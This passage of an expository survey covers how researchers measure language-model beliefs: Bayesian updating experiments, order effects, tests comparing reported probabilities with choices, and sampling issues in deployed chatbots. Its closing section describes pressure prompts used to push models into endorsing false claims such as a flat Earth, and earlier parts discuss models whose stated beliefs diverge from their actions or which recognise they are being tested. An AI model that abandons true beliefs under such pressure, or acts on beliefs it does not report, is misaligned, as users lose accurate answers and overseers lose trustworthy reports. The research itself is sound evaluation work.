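Coherence at one time doesn't show that a model responds correctly to evidence. Conditionalization makes a precise prediction about this. Suppose an agent has even prior odds that the bakery is open, and then learns something that is four times as likely if the bakery is open as if it is closed. The odds become 4 to 1, so the new credence should be 0.80. If the agent instead reports 0.65, its odds are only about 1.86 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, where equally strong pieces of evidence move an agent equally far, it has gone

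$$\frac{\ln 1.86}{\ln 4} \approx 0.45$$

or 45%, of the way.

To compare models with this standard, a tester needs the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured each of them separately, using token probabilities. In one example, a speaker has been discussing literature:

1. For the prior, they measured how probable "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" were after "My favourite author is".
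2. For the likelihoods, they made the speaker name one of the authors and measured how probable it was that the speaker would then express a preference for "social observers".
3. For the posterior, they put that preference first and measured the probabilities of the two names again.

Writing $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the authors and $x$ for the stated preference, the expected and observed changes in the log odds are

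$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The two are equal for an agent that conditionalizes. Imran and colleagues calculated both for 6,460 combinations of alternatives, evidence and earlier conversation, in ten categories such as novelists. They call the correlation between them the Bayesian coherence coefficient. The table shows some of the results:

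| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 70.4% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models had higher coefficients. Across all the models, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. This correlation doesn't measure how well any model followed Bayes' theorem, and even the largest Qwen model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

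The coefficient is also insensitive to the size of the updates. A model that always moved exactly 45% as far as it should would have a perfect coefficient of 1. The gradient of the line through the data detects this better. It would be 1 for an agent that conditionalizes, but it was below 1 for every model, ranging from 0.295 to 0.482 in the published table. With even prior odds and evidence that favours one side by 4 to 1, these gradients correspond to new credences of 0.60 to 0.66 instead of 0.80.

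Imran and colleagues do not settle what causes this under-updating, but they note that the gradient was lower when the evidence sentences were less probable. Measurement error could also lower the gradient. If a model updated perfectly and only the measured likelihoods contained random errors, the gradient would equal the square of the coefficient. For the largest Qwen model this would be 0.55, not far above the measured 0.48. The low gradients are therefore weaker evidence of cautious updating than they seem.

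Token probabilities are a questionable measure of credence in this experiment, as Imran and colleagues acknowledge. People may write "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading social observers" more or less often than the same two sentences in reverse, so even a perfect predictor of text could give the two orders probabilities that violate Bayes' theorem. All the models were also only pre-trained, with no later training towards truthful answers. By Hofweber and colleagues' argument, such models have no beliefs that could be irrational.

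The trend with size may also depend on how one scores the models. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' theorem than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier score, which measured errors instead of correlations, penalised models for making more confident predictions. They tested no model above about 15 billion parameters, so their result doesn't show whether the trend continues in the much larger models now in use.

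### Incomplete, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used less orderly evidence and compared all three measures. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, and supplied a correct explanation, half of one, a false one or an explanation that belonged to another question. They also tried correct explanations with false sentences added. The average stated confidence of GPT-3.5-turbo was:

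| Evidence in the prompt | Science | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.851 | 0.740 |
| correct | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| half of the correct explanation | 0.928 | 0.960 |
| correct, with false sentences added | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| false | 0.827 | 0.931 |
| belonging to another question | 0.714 | 0.765 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models followed Bayesian principles when the evidence was correct but not in other cases. For instance, evidence about another question should not change the model's confidence, but it lowered confidence on science questions from 0.851 to 0.714. Confidence stayed closer to its original level when the evidence came from a completely different subject, so material that looked relevant may have distracted the models.

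The results for false evidence are harder to interpret. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Confidence was measured for whatever answer the model gave, so the rise does not necessarily show a failure to respond to unfavourable evidence. If a false explanation persuaded the model that the answer was 12 instead of 15, it could reasonably be more confident in 12 than it had been in 15. Bayes' theorem concerns how the credence in one proposition changes, so testing whether the model follows it would require asking for the probability of the same answer before and after the model sees the evidence.

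The three measures also responded differently to changes in the evidence. Stronger evidence, including evidence from a more reliable source, raised stated confidence and confidence from repeated sampling, but didn't reliably raise token probabilities. Evidence that belonged to another question lowered stated confidence and token probabilities, but didn't clearly lower confidence from repeated sampling. Whether a model appears to "ignore the reliability of its sources" may therefore depend on the measure. Both models are from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not fail in the same ways.

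### The order of the evidence

An agent that conditionalizes on two pieces of evidence ends up with the same credences whichever comes first, because multiplying the prior odds by the two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. Testers can therefore check whether a model's credences depend on the order of the evidence without knowing the correct likelihoods.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects how models judge a defendant's guilt, using historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. They split the testimony in each trial into items and gave these to a model in three rounds, with the items most favourable to conviction first in one version and last in the other. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Without instructions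 on how to update, their judgements were only partly invariant to the order.

For trials where the items were roughly independent, Cheng and colleagues also estimated the correct Bayesian credences. The larger models' credences correlated moderately with these estimates, and the smaller models' credences correlated less. But the estimates relied on another model's ratings of how strong each item was, so some of the disagreement may be about the strength of the testimony, which is a matter of judgement, rather than about how to combine it.

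Lei and Cooper found order effects in their experiments with curves too. As a model received more points, its confidence (measured by token probabilities) first fell and then recovered. It fell earlier when the most informative points came first. They compared the models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method whose final predictions don't depend on the order of the points. The language models could end with different predictions when the same points came in a different order.

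The dependence on order is a clearer fault than the dip, because a Bayesian agent can also become less confident as it rules out possibilities. For example, learning that the lights were off lowered the credence in "open" from 0.82 to 0.625. Lei and Cooper note that each new point can only rule out curves, and they take the dip as a sign that the models revised their beliefs, but ruling out curves could also produce a dip.

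Order effects can also be reasonable if the order carries information. A model might infer that a prosecutor who leads with weak testimony has nothing better, or that a later message corrects an earlier one. A tester can make such inferences less likely by telling the model that the order is random.

### Changing a model's weights

The experiments described above put the evidence in the prompt. Developers can also change a model's answers by editing its weights, for example to correct an outdated fact. A good edit should also change the model's credences in related claims. If the model now assigns a high probability to the claim that the bakery has moved to another street, it should no longer assign a high probability to the claim that the bakery is at its old address.

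In 2024, Hase and colleagues compared edited models with a Bayesian standard. Nobody can calculate what an ideal agent should conclude from real training text, because it is too large and inconsistent, so they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency they could control. According to Hofweber and colleagues, who took part in the work, the model's probabilities appeared to reflect how consistent the training text was, but after editing they were far from those of an ideal Bayesian agent.

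Hofweber and colleagues do not think this makes the model irrational, because they regard an edit as an outside intervention rather than the model's own response to evidence. They also doubt that the norm of conditionalization applies to current language models at all, since it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive the world. But they think the resulting beliefs should be coherent with one another, at least in a model trained to be truthful.

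### Calculating with Bayes' rule and updating by it

A model that can solve textbook problems about Bayes' theorem may not use the theorem to revise its own credences. If a prompt gives a prior probability of 0.5 and evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, an answer of 0.80 shows that the model can do the calculation. Because the tester supplied both numbers, the answer doesn't show what the model itself believed or how it would react to the same evidence in an ordinary conversation.

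Cheng and colleagues' trial experiments show how much the instructions matter. They gave models explicit rules for updating, including Bayes' theorem and several rules that psychologists and economists use to describe human errors. One of these, from the economist David Grether, raises the prior odds and the likelihood ratio to powers:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha}$$

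Bayes' theorem is the case where both powers are 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.45$, an agent with even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of 4 reaches a credence of 0.65, like the under-updating agent above. Large models could approximate both the correct rule and the distorted ones when the prompt described them, but small models often couldn't. A model's ability to follow Bayes' theorem on request therefore doesn't show how it usually updates, since it can follow an incorrect rule just as readily.

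Even when a model applies Bayes' theorem to its own estimates, the result can conflict with its other answers. Suppose it writes, "The prior is 0.5 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability is 0.80." In separate conversations, it may give a prior of 0.6 for the same claim and likelihoods whose ratio is 2. Those answers imply a new credence of 0.75, so the model's calculation used inputs that don't match its usual estimates. A tester who checked only the calculation would not notice this, because it contains no mistake.

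To find out how a model normally updates, the tester can elicit the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior in separate conversations, without mentioning Bayes' theorem, and repeat the test with different wordings and orders of evidence. The tester can then ask for the posterior again with an instruction to use the theorem. Suppose the model's own prior and likelihoods imply a posterior of 0.80. If it reports 0.65 without the instruction and 0.80 with it, it can update correctly but doesn't do so by default.

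## Experiments that compare reported belief with choices

A model may report a probability of 0.8 that a bakery is open and then advise a user not to walk there. Dutch books built from stated probabilities, such as those of Andrews and Sarkar, cannot detect this mismatch because they compare reports only with other reports. To detect it, a tester must also collect the model's choices and have a theory of which choices fit which beliefs.

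### Savage's theorem

In expected utility theory, an agent has a credence in each world and a utility for each consequence, and it chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by its credences. In 1954 Leonard Savage worked backwards from choices to beliefs. He considered an agent's preferences among "acts", where an act $f$ produces a consequence $f(w)$ in each world $w$. He proved that if these preferences are orderly enough, there are credences $C$ and utilities $u$ such that

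$$f \succsim g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sum_w C(w)\,u(f(w)) \;\ge\; \sum_w C(w)\,u(g(w))$$

Here $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". The sum is a simplification, because Savage's own theorem needs infinitely many worlds.

An agent with orderly preferences can compare any two acts, and its preferences contain no cycles. They also satisfy the sure-thing principle, under which worlds where two acts have the same consequence make no difference to the choice between them. For example, if two plans both involve staying at home when it rains, the choice between them should depend only on what they involve when it is dry.

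Savage derives credences from choices between bets. Suppose an agent can choose between a bet that pays a prize if the bakery is open and one that pays the same prize if the café is open. If it chooses the first bet, it considers the bakery more likely to be open. Savage requires the agent to make the same choice whatever the prize. To turn these comparisons into numbers, he assumes that the agent can divide the possibilities as finely as necessary, as with a lottery that has very many tickets. This assumption also excludes orderings that match no probability function, like the one that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg constructed.

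The theorem covers preferences among all conceivable acts, but Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a tester has only a finite set of choices.

### Separating belief from utility

In Savage's theorem only one set of credences fits the agent's preferences, but this depends on the assumption that a consequence is equally valuable in every world. Suppose a model prefers $10 if the bakery is open to $10 if it is closed. It may consider "open" more likely. Or it may consider the two equally likely, but value money more when there is bread to buy:

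| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Credence, first explanation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of $10, first explanation | 1 | 1 |
| Credence, second explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of $10, second explanation | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Credence times utility is 0.8 for "open" and 0.2 for "closed" in both explanations. If we scale all other utilities in the same way, the two explanations predict the same choice between every pair of acts. More generally, the predicted choices stay the same if we replace the credences $C$ with any credences $C'$ that are above 0 in every world, and multiply the utilities in each world $w$ by $C(w)/C'(w)$.

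The same problem arises in medicine even without such unusual utilities. A doctor who wants to minimise expected loss should treat a patient if the probability of illness exceeds $F/(F+M)$, where $F$ is the loss from treating a healthy patient and $M$ the loss from missing a sick one. This threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.2 if missing a sick patient is four times as bad. A model may therefore recommend treatment because it rates illness as probable, or only because it gives missed cases a large weight.

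One solution is to take the model's reported probabilities as given. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder ask a model for probabilities and choices, then estimate the costs that best explain the choices. If the model's choices are based on probabilities other than those it reports, the estimated costs will be wrong. Another solution is to state the costs in the prompt. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) does this in 20 domains, though some of its prompts withhold the costs. It also compares its measures of coherence with the level that sampling noise would produce. Stating the costs works only if the model adopts them.

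### Diagnoses and decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked language models' reported beliefs against their choices without assuming particular utilities. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. The heart disease task used hospital records, and the diabetes task used survey data. The tasks on fever and on colic in crying infants used probabilistic models built by a paediatrics expert.

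Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The researchers described a patient and asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate context, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could decide if the condition was likely, and what it would say if it had to decide. They recorded the action as "yes", "no" or "defer". Because the contexts were separate, the reported number could not influence the action, whereas it can when experimenters question people.

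Real agents rarely maximise expected utility exactly, so Yamin and colleagues use a looser standard. Their near-rational agent chooses action $a$ with probability $q_a$, and picks these probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,\text{EU}(a) - R(q)$$

Here $\text{EU}(a)$ is the expected utility of the action, and $R$ is a convex penalty that depends on the agent. With one penalty, the agent usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one. With another, it trades off expected utility against staying close to a default policy, as in many methods for fine-tuning language models. The agent's utilities can depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the condition. If they could also depend on the rest of the patient's description, one could explain any choice by assigning that action a high utility for that patient.

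The results below come from the first version of the paper, except where noted. The revised version, from May 2026, replaces two of the tests with more general ones. Its conclusion is similar: the reports are imperfect summaries of the information behind the choices, but the discrepancies are small for the strongest models.

### Whether the outcome still predicts the action

Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.6 that each of 100 bakeries is open, then advises a user to visit 60 of them and avoid the other 40. If the reports contain everything the model believes about which bakeries are open, the share of open bakeries should be about the same in both groups. If 80% of the first group are open and only 30% of the second, the model used information in its advice that is missing from its reports. Yamin and colleagues express this as a requirement that the action and the true outcome be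 independent given the reported probability, which can hold even if the reports aren't calibrated.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Yamin and colleagues estimated how much information the outcome and the action share once the report is known, and every 95% confidence interval was above zero. To measure the size of the failure, they trained a program to predict the action from the report, and then from the report and the outcome together. The table shows how much the outcome reduced the prediction error, in per cent:

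| Task | GPT-5, high | GPT-5, minimal | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Infant crying | 11.5 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fever | 4.7 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 2.8 | −2.4 | 12.3 |

Knowing the outcome improved prediction by less than 5% in nine of the 16 combinations. For GPT-5, the improvement was smaller with high reasoning in every task. The improvement in prediction and the estimate of shared information do not always agree. Llama-4 Scout had the largest estimate of shared information on infant crying, where knowing the outcome hardly improved prediction.

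A model might also treat some patients differently for reasons unrelated to the probability, such as extra caution with older people. Yamin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after giving the program the patient's description. The improvements were usually smaller, but 12 of 16 remained statistically significant. The revised version reverses the comparison and checks whether the action improves a prediction of the outcome.

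A model can fail this test without knowing more than it says. If reports are noisy or rounded, a model can report 0.6 for two patients when its credences are 0.55 and 0.65, and its actions may then reflect a difference that is missing from its reports. Reports did vary between runs, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.1. The model may also have one credence when it reports and another when it acts, because it does each in a separate context and could reason differently. Smolin and Wilder found in other models that different reasoning about the same case leads to different probabilities.

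### Whether choices rise with the reported probability

If a model's reported probabilities guide its choices, it should be more likely to diagnose an illness when it reports a higher probability of that illness. The first version of the paper sorted the reports into bins and compared two actions at a time. For the choice between "yes" and "no", 15 of the 16 combinations had no statistically significant violations of this pattern. The exception was Llama-4 Scout on diabetes, where half of the comparisons between bins went in the opposite direction.

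Violations were more common in comparisons that involved deferral. They appeared in four combinations when the researchers compared "yes" with "defer", and in five when they compared "defer" with "no". GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations in any task.

Some of the violations may be products of the method. Suppose a model's choices change like this:

| Reported probability | No | Defer | Yes |
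|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The model has clearly moved towards "yes", and it defers less often because it diagnoses more often. But the ratio of "defer" to "no" falls from 3:5 to 1:3, which counts as a violation if we look at those two actions alone. The revised test uses all three actions together. It gives each action a value for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and requires the average value to rise with the reported probability. With 0 for "no", 0.5 for "defer" and 1 for "yes", the average in this example rises from 0.35 to 0.65, so the model passes. Yamin and colleagues don't assume these values, but use a program to search for any that make the average rise throughout.

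### Scoring rules as incentives

Economists who want people to report their credences honestly often pay them according to a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which people maximize their expected payment only by reporting their actual credence. If the payment depended on absolute error instead, someone with a credence of 0.8 would expect to earn more by reporting 1. Paying people by a proper scoring rule works only if they want the money. Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify a similar assumption about a model, or to make a simulated reward credible to one.

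They nonetheless checked whether reports changed when the prompt announced a scoring rule or told the model to use Bayesian reasoning. The table shows the typical change from the standard prompt, next to the variation between runs of the standard prompt:

| Model | Variation between runs | Squared error | Absolute error | Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
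| GPT-5, minimal | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that changing the scoring rule made about as little difference as running the same prompt again, except for Llama-4 Scout. This conclusion slightly favors the models, because the changes are between averages of five runs, which should vary less than single runs. The revised paper reports only the results for squared error.

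The results for absolute error are the most informative about incentives. If a model's reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, following the incentive to report only 0 or 1 would move them by about 0.29. GPT-5's reports moved far less. It may have reported honestly despite the incentive, or ignored the incentive. The prompt also asked for its "best probability estimate", which gave it a reason to disregard the scoring rule.

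### Whether reports average correctly

The last test compares reports with other reports. A credence must equal the average of the credences the agent would have after learning each possible answer to a further question, weighted by how likely each answer is. If a model gives "open" a probability of 0.9 when the lights are on and 0.4 when they are off, and gives a probability of 0.8 to the lights being on, its overall probability for "open" should be $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. Yamin and colleagues ran this test with further facts about the patient.

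The errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the tests involving choices did not necessarily do well here. GPT-5 with high reasoning, for example, had no violations when the researchers compared its reports with its choices, but it showed no clear advantage in averaging. A model can therefore act in line with each of its reports even when the reports are inconsistent with one another, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

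### Why passing does not prove belief

Yamin and colleagues give an example of an agent that reports a random number between 0 and 1 and then chooses an action at random. It passes the first test because its actions contain no information about the outcome, but its reports don't express a belief, so the tester must also check that choices change when the reports change.

The revised version proves that a tester can learn nothing from reports, actions and outcomes alone beyond what these two tests show. If the data pass both, some near-rational agent whose credences equal the reports would produce the same data. The model can then be described as such an agent, but it may work differently inside. For instance, the patient's description could influence the model's reports and actions separately, with no common state behind them. Only an intervention on the model could rule this out, although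 Yamin and colleagues present their work as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition.

The tests also don't check whether the reported numbers are exactly right. Suppose a model acts on credences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 but reports their squares, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. Each report still identifies one credence, and higher reports still go with higher credences, so the model passes both tests. For yes-or-no questions like these diagnoses, passing is therefore evidence of how the model ranks the patients by likelihood of illness, but not of its exact credence for each. Wilder, who took part in the study, concludes that it is useful to describe models as having beliefs, at least for such simple tasks.

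### Bets and hypothetical stakes

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Pal and colleagues, tested whether models bet in the same direction as their beliefs. For example, a model with a credence of 0.7 that the bakery is open should pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it is, while a model with a credence of 0.5 should sell that bet at the same price. As the title indicates, the models' actions did not always fit their beliefs. Yamin and colleagues describe the paper as perhaps the closest to their own, but object that it has no formal account of when beliefs and actions should correspond.

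The direction of a bet is a fairly reliable sign of belief. An agent that dislikes risk may refuse a bet it considers favourable, but it has no reason to take one it considers unfavourable. This holds only if the agent prefers more money to less, and models may not. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models divide money between themselves and others. Most favoured equal splits, more strongly than people usually do in such experiments. The models moved towards maximising their own payoff when the prompt hid the social setting. A bet in the wrong direction could therefore reflect a model's preferences in that setting rather than its beliefs.

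A more basic doubt is whether a model has anything to gain or lose from its choices. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out that someone who consistently invests in the stock market shows that they expect it to rise, whereas a model only produces tokens. This is less of a problem when those tokens control a tool that places an order or spends a budget. But in the diagnostic experiments, the "action" was itself an answer to a question about whether the patient was likely to be ill. If that answer matches a stated probability, the match is weaker evidence than if a decision with real consequences did.

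Hypothetical choices can still be evidence of belief. A model that describes how a sensible doctor would act may use the doctor's preferences, but it must still use its own information about the patient. A tester can vary the stakes to see whether they affect the model's choices. Suppose a bet that the bakery is open wins $1 or loses $L$ dollars. An agent that only wants money and has a credence of 0.8 that the bakery is open should accept when $L$ is below 4 and refuse when it is above 4. If the model keeps accepting as $L$ rises from 1 to 100, it is either almost certain that the bakery is open or indifferent to the stakes.

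### Testing belief and utility together

Andrews proposes to test whether an agent's choices are coherent in Savage's sense without asking it for any probabilities. He relies on a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that applies to finite data. The agent has a budget and can buy claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world. The tester repeats this with different prices. The theorem gives a condition that the purchases meet exactly when some credences and some utility function together explain all of them. The utility function must be one where each extra dollar adds utility, but never more than the dollar before.

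For example, suppose a model has $10 to spend in each of two rounds:

| Round | Price of "open" | Price of "closed" | Buys "open" | Buys "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | $0.80 | $0.20 | 12 | 2 |

In the second round, "open" has become more expensive and "closed" cheaper, but the model buys more of the first and less of the second. The condition requires the product of certain price ratios to be at most 1. Here it is

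$$\frac{0.80}{0.50} \times \frac{0.50}{0.20} = 4$$

so no fixed credences and utilities of this kind explain both purchases. Andrews also measures the size of a failure by ignoring small differences between payoffs until the data pass. In this example, the tester has to ignore differences of up to about 17%, the difference between 10 and 12.

Andrews reports that no one seems to have run such a test on a language model. He cites a 2023 study that tested only preferences. GPT-3.5 divided budgets between pairs of goods, and its choices scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 means a perfect fit with some utility function. This score measures how consistent the model's preferences were, but it provides no evidence about its credences.

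Failing the test would not always be a fault either. Andrews cites a 2026 study which found that models prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose a model would rather bet on a fair coin than on the bakery being open, and would also rather bet on the coin than on the bakery being closed. No single credence explains this, because "open" and "closed" would both need a credence below 0.5. A set of credences from 0.3 to 0.7 does explain it, if the model judges each bet by its worst case. Andrews also stresses that a model could pass by being coherent and still have terrible credences and goals. He recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a test, since choices made in different roles may not belong to one decision-maker.

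### Choices as evidence of categorical and ordinal belief

Choices between bets with the same prize can show which claim a model considers more likely, but not how likely it considers each one, provided that the model wants the prize and values it equally under either bet. The tester can then check the choices for cycles, as with direct comparisons.

Bets on combinations can also distinguish a plausibility ordering from credences. If Mira compares propositions by their most plausible worlds, "the bakery is open" ties with "the lights are on", so she is indifferent between bets on the two. If her ranking reflects credences, she prefers the bet on the lights, because she ranks "closed, lights on" above "open, lights off". Adding a cent to one prize and then to the other would distinguish indifference from preference. An indifferent agent that cares about money would choose the larger prize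 each time, while an agent with a clear preference would choose the same bet both times.

Categorical belief is harder to infer from choices. An agent that has ruled out every world where the bakery is closed should accept any bet that wins if it is open, however large the possible loss. If a model accepts the bet when it could lose $1 but refuses when it could lose $100, a fixed set of worlds does not explain its choices. Higher stakes could make the model reconsider worlds it had ruled out, but then its belief set would depend on the bet.

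The decisions in the diagnostic experiments resemble categorical answers, since "yes", "no" and "defer" correspond to belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. Under the Lockean thesis, a model should switch from "no" to "defer" and then to "yes" at fixed credences. The near absence of violations between "yes" and "no" fits this, but it would also fit a gradual rise in the share of "yes" answers. A tester could look for a threshold by plotting that share against the reported probability. A sudden jump at the same value in every task would support a single threshold. If the jump came at 0.3 for heart disease and 0.7 for colic, the model would more likely be weighing how bad each mistake would be.

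## Measuring belief in deployed models, and checking it against internal states

Someone who wants to know what a chatbot believes usually sees only its text, which is less than the researchers who ran the experiments above had. The provider chooses the settings that produce the text and can replace the model at any time.

### What users can see and control

Access varies between providers, and between models from the same provider. Some APIs return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, while others return only the text. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a user's opinion affects a model's probabilities, relied on numbers the model wrote, partly because token probabilities may be unavailable. Many providers hide the reasoning that a model generates before its answer, or show only a summary. Some also fix the sampling settings, as Andrews and Sarkar found.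 Providers change these rules, so a tester should check the documentation for the exact model and record the date.

| What the tester has | What the tester can measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with unknown settings | Answer frequencies, stated probabilities, choices | How far the settings distort the frequencies |
| Text, at temperature 1 with no top-p restriction | The same, with undistorted frequencies | How often rare answers occur, unless there are many calls |
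| Probabilities of the top few tokens | A range for the probability of assent | How the remaining probability divides |
| Weights and activations | All token probabilities, probe readings, effects of interventions | What the activations represent |

A partial list of token probabilities can leave a wide range of possible credences. Suppose an interface returns the five most likely first words of a reply to "Is it the case that the bakery is open?": "Yes" (0.42), "No" (0.12), "It" (0.10), "Sure" (0.08) and "I" (0.08). Replies that begin with "It" or "I" could assent or dissent, and so could replies that begin with unlisted tokens, which have a total probability of 0.20. The credence formula of Hofweber and colleagues gives 0.50 if all these unclear replies dissent and 0.88 if they all assent.

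When a model reasons before it answers, a single token probability reflects only one chain of reasoning, so the tester has to repeat the whole call to sample others. If the provider hides the reasoning, the tester also can't see signs that the model recognised the test, such as the mentions of Moore that Zheng and colleagues found.

### Why identical calls give different answers

Sampling is the main reason the same prompt can produce different replies. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests the provider processes together. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply can then change too.

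Calls that look identical to the user may also have different inputs. A chatbot with a search tool may find the bakery's opening hours in one call and miss them in the next. A chatbot with memory may use what the user asked yesterday, so its answers are not independent. The system prompt in a provider's app may contain the date and instructions about tone, while a programmer who uses the same model directly may send no system prompt. If the believer is the model together with its system prompt, that programmer is testing a different believer from the one in the app.

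Providers also serve new models under old names. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner in autumn 2025 and again in February 2026, when the same names referred to a newer version. A tester can look for such changes by repeating a fixed set of questions at intervals. If a model answers that the bakery is open in 90 of 100 calls in March and in 78 of 100 in June, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so a drop of 0.12 is unlikely to be chance. But a tester who tracks 40 questions should expect about two of them to differ by two standard errors or more even if the model hasn't changed.

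### How much repetition helps

If a model gives an answer in a share $f$ of $n$ independent calls, the standard error of that share is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

With 90 "Yes" answers in 100 calls, the standard error is 0.03, and the model's long-run frequency of "Yes" probably lies between about 0.83 and 0.95. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 900 calls. The formula is misleading when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1. If all 100 answers are "Yes", it gives a standard error of zero, but a model that answers "Yes" 97% of the time would also produce that result in about one of every 20 runs of 100 calls.

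When the tester wants to know how a model answers a question in general, and not just one wording of it, repeating the same prompt soon stops helping. Suppose the model says "Yes" 70% of the time on average, but the rate differs between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2:

| Design | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wordings, 10 calls each | 100 | 0.075 |
| 10 wordings, 100 calls each | 1,000 | 0.065 |
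| 100 wordings, 1 call each | 100 | 0.046 |

A hundred wordings with one call each do better than ten wordings with a hundred calls each, at a tenth of the cost.

None of this makes a frequency a credence. The temperature alone can raise a frequency from 0.75 to 0.9, as the bakery example at the start showed. A tester who doesn't know the temperature could measure the frequency of 0.9 to three decimal places and still not know the undistorted figure, or whether either figure is the model's credence.

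Instead of asking a model the same question repeatedly, Atwell and colleagues asked it once how many times out of ten it would call a claim true. They then compared this number with the probability that Bayes' theorem gives from the model's other answers. GPT-4o-mini's typical error was 0.42 with this method and 0.20 when it stated a probability directly. They did not compare the predicted counts with ten real answers, so it is unclear whether the models mispredicted their own answers or correctly predicted answers that would be inconsistent.

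### Firm answers under pressure

Repeated single questions show how stable an answer is when nobody objects to it. Sokol and colleagues asked what happens when somebody does, and whether language models have core beliefs, meaning beliefs that an agent could not give up without revising much else. They distinguish core beliefs from certainty, since someone can be certain of a fact on which nothing else depends. The idea draws on Wittgenstein's "hinge propositions", which people don't ordinarily doubt because doubt itself relies on them, and on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web with a centre and an edge. It also resembles Gärdenfors's account of entrenchment.

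They picked five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Of the five true beliefs that these claims contradict, they regard the one about Spain's capital as the least central. Each conversation started with the false claim, which the model rejected. The user then tried four kinds of pressure:

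- Epistemic prompts told the model that it was repeating patterns from training data it had no way to check.
- Relational prompts asked it to trust the user more than the anonymous texts it learned from.
- Meta-argumentative prompts attacked its way of arguing, for instance by accusing it of conceding points and then avoiding the consequences.
- Concession exploitation turned its earlier admissions against it.

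The prompts offered no evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it only disclaimed certainty while still affirming the true claim.

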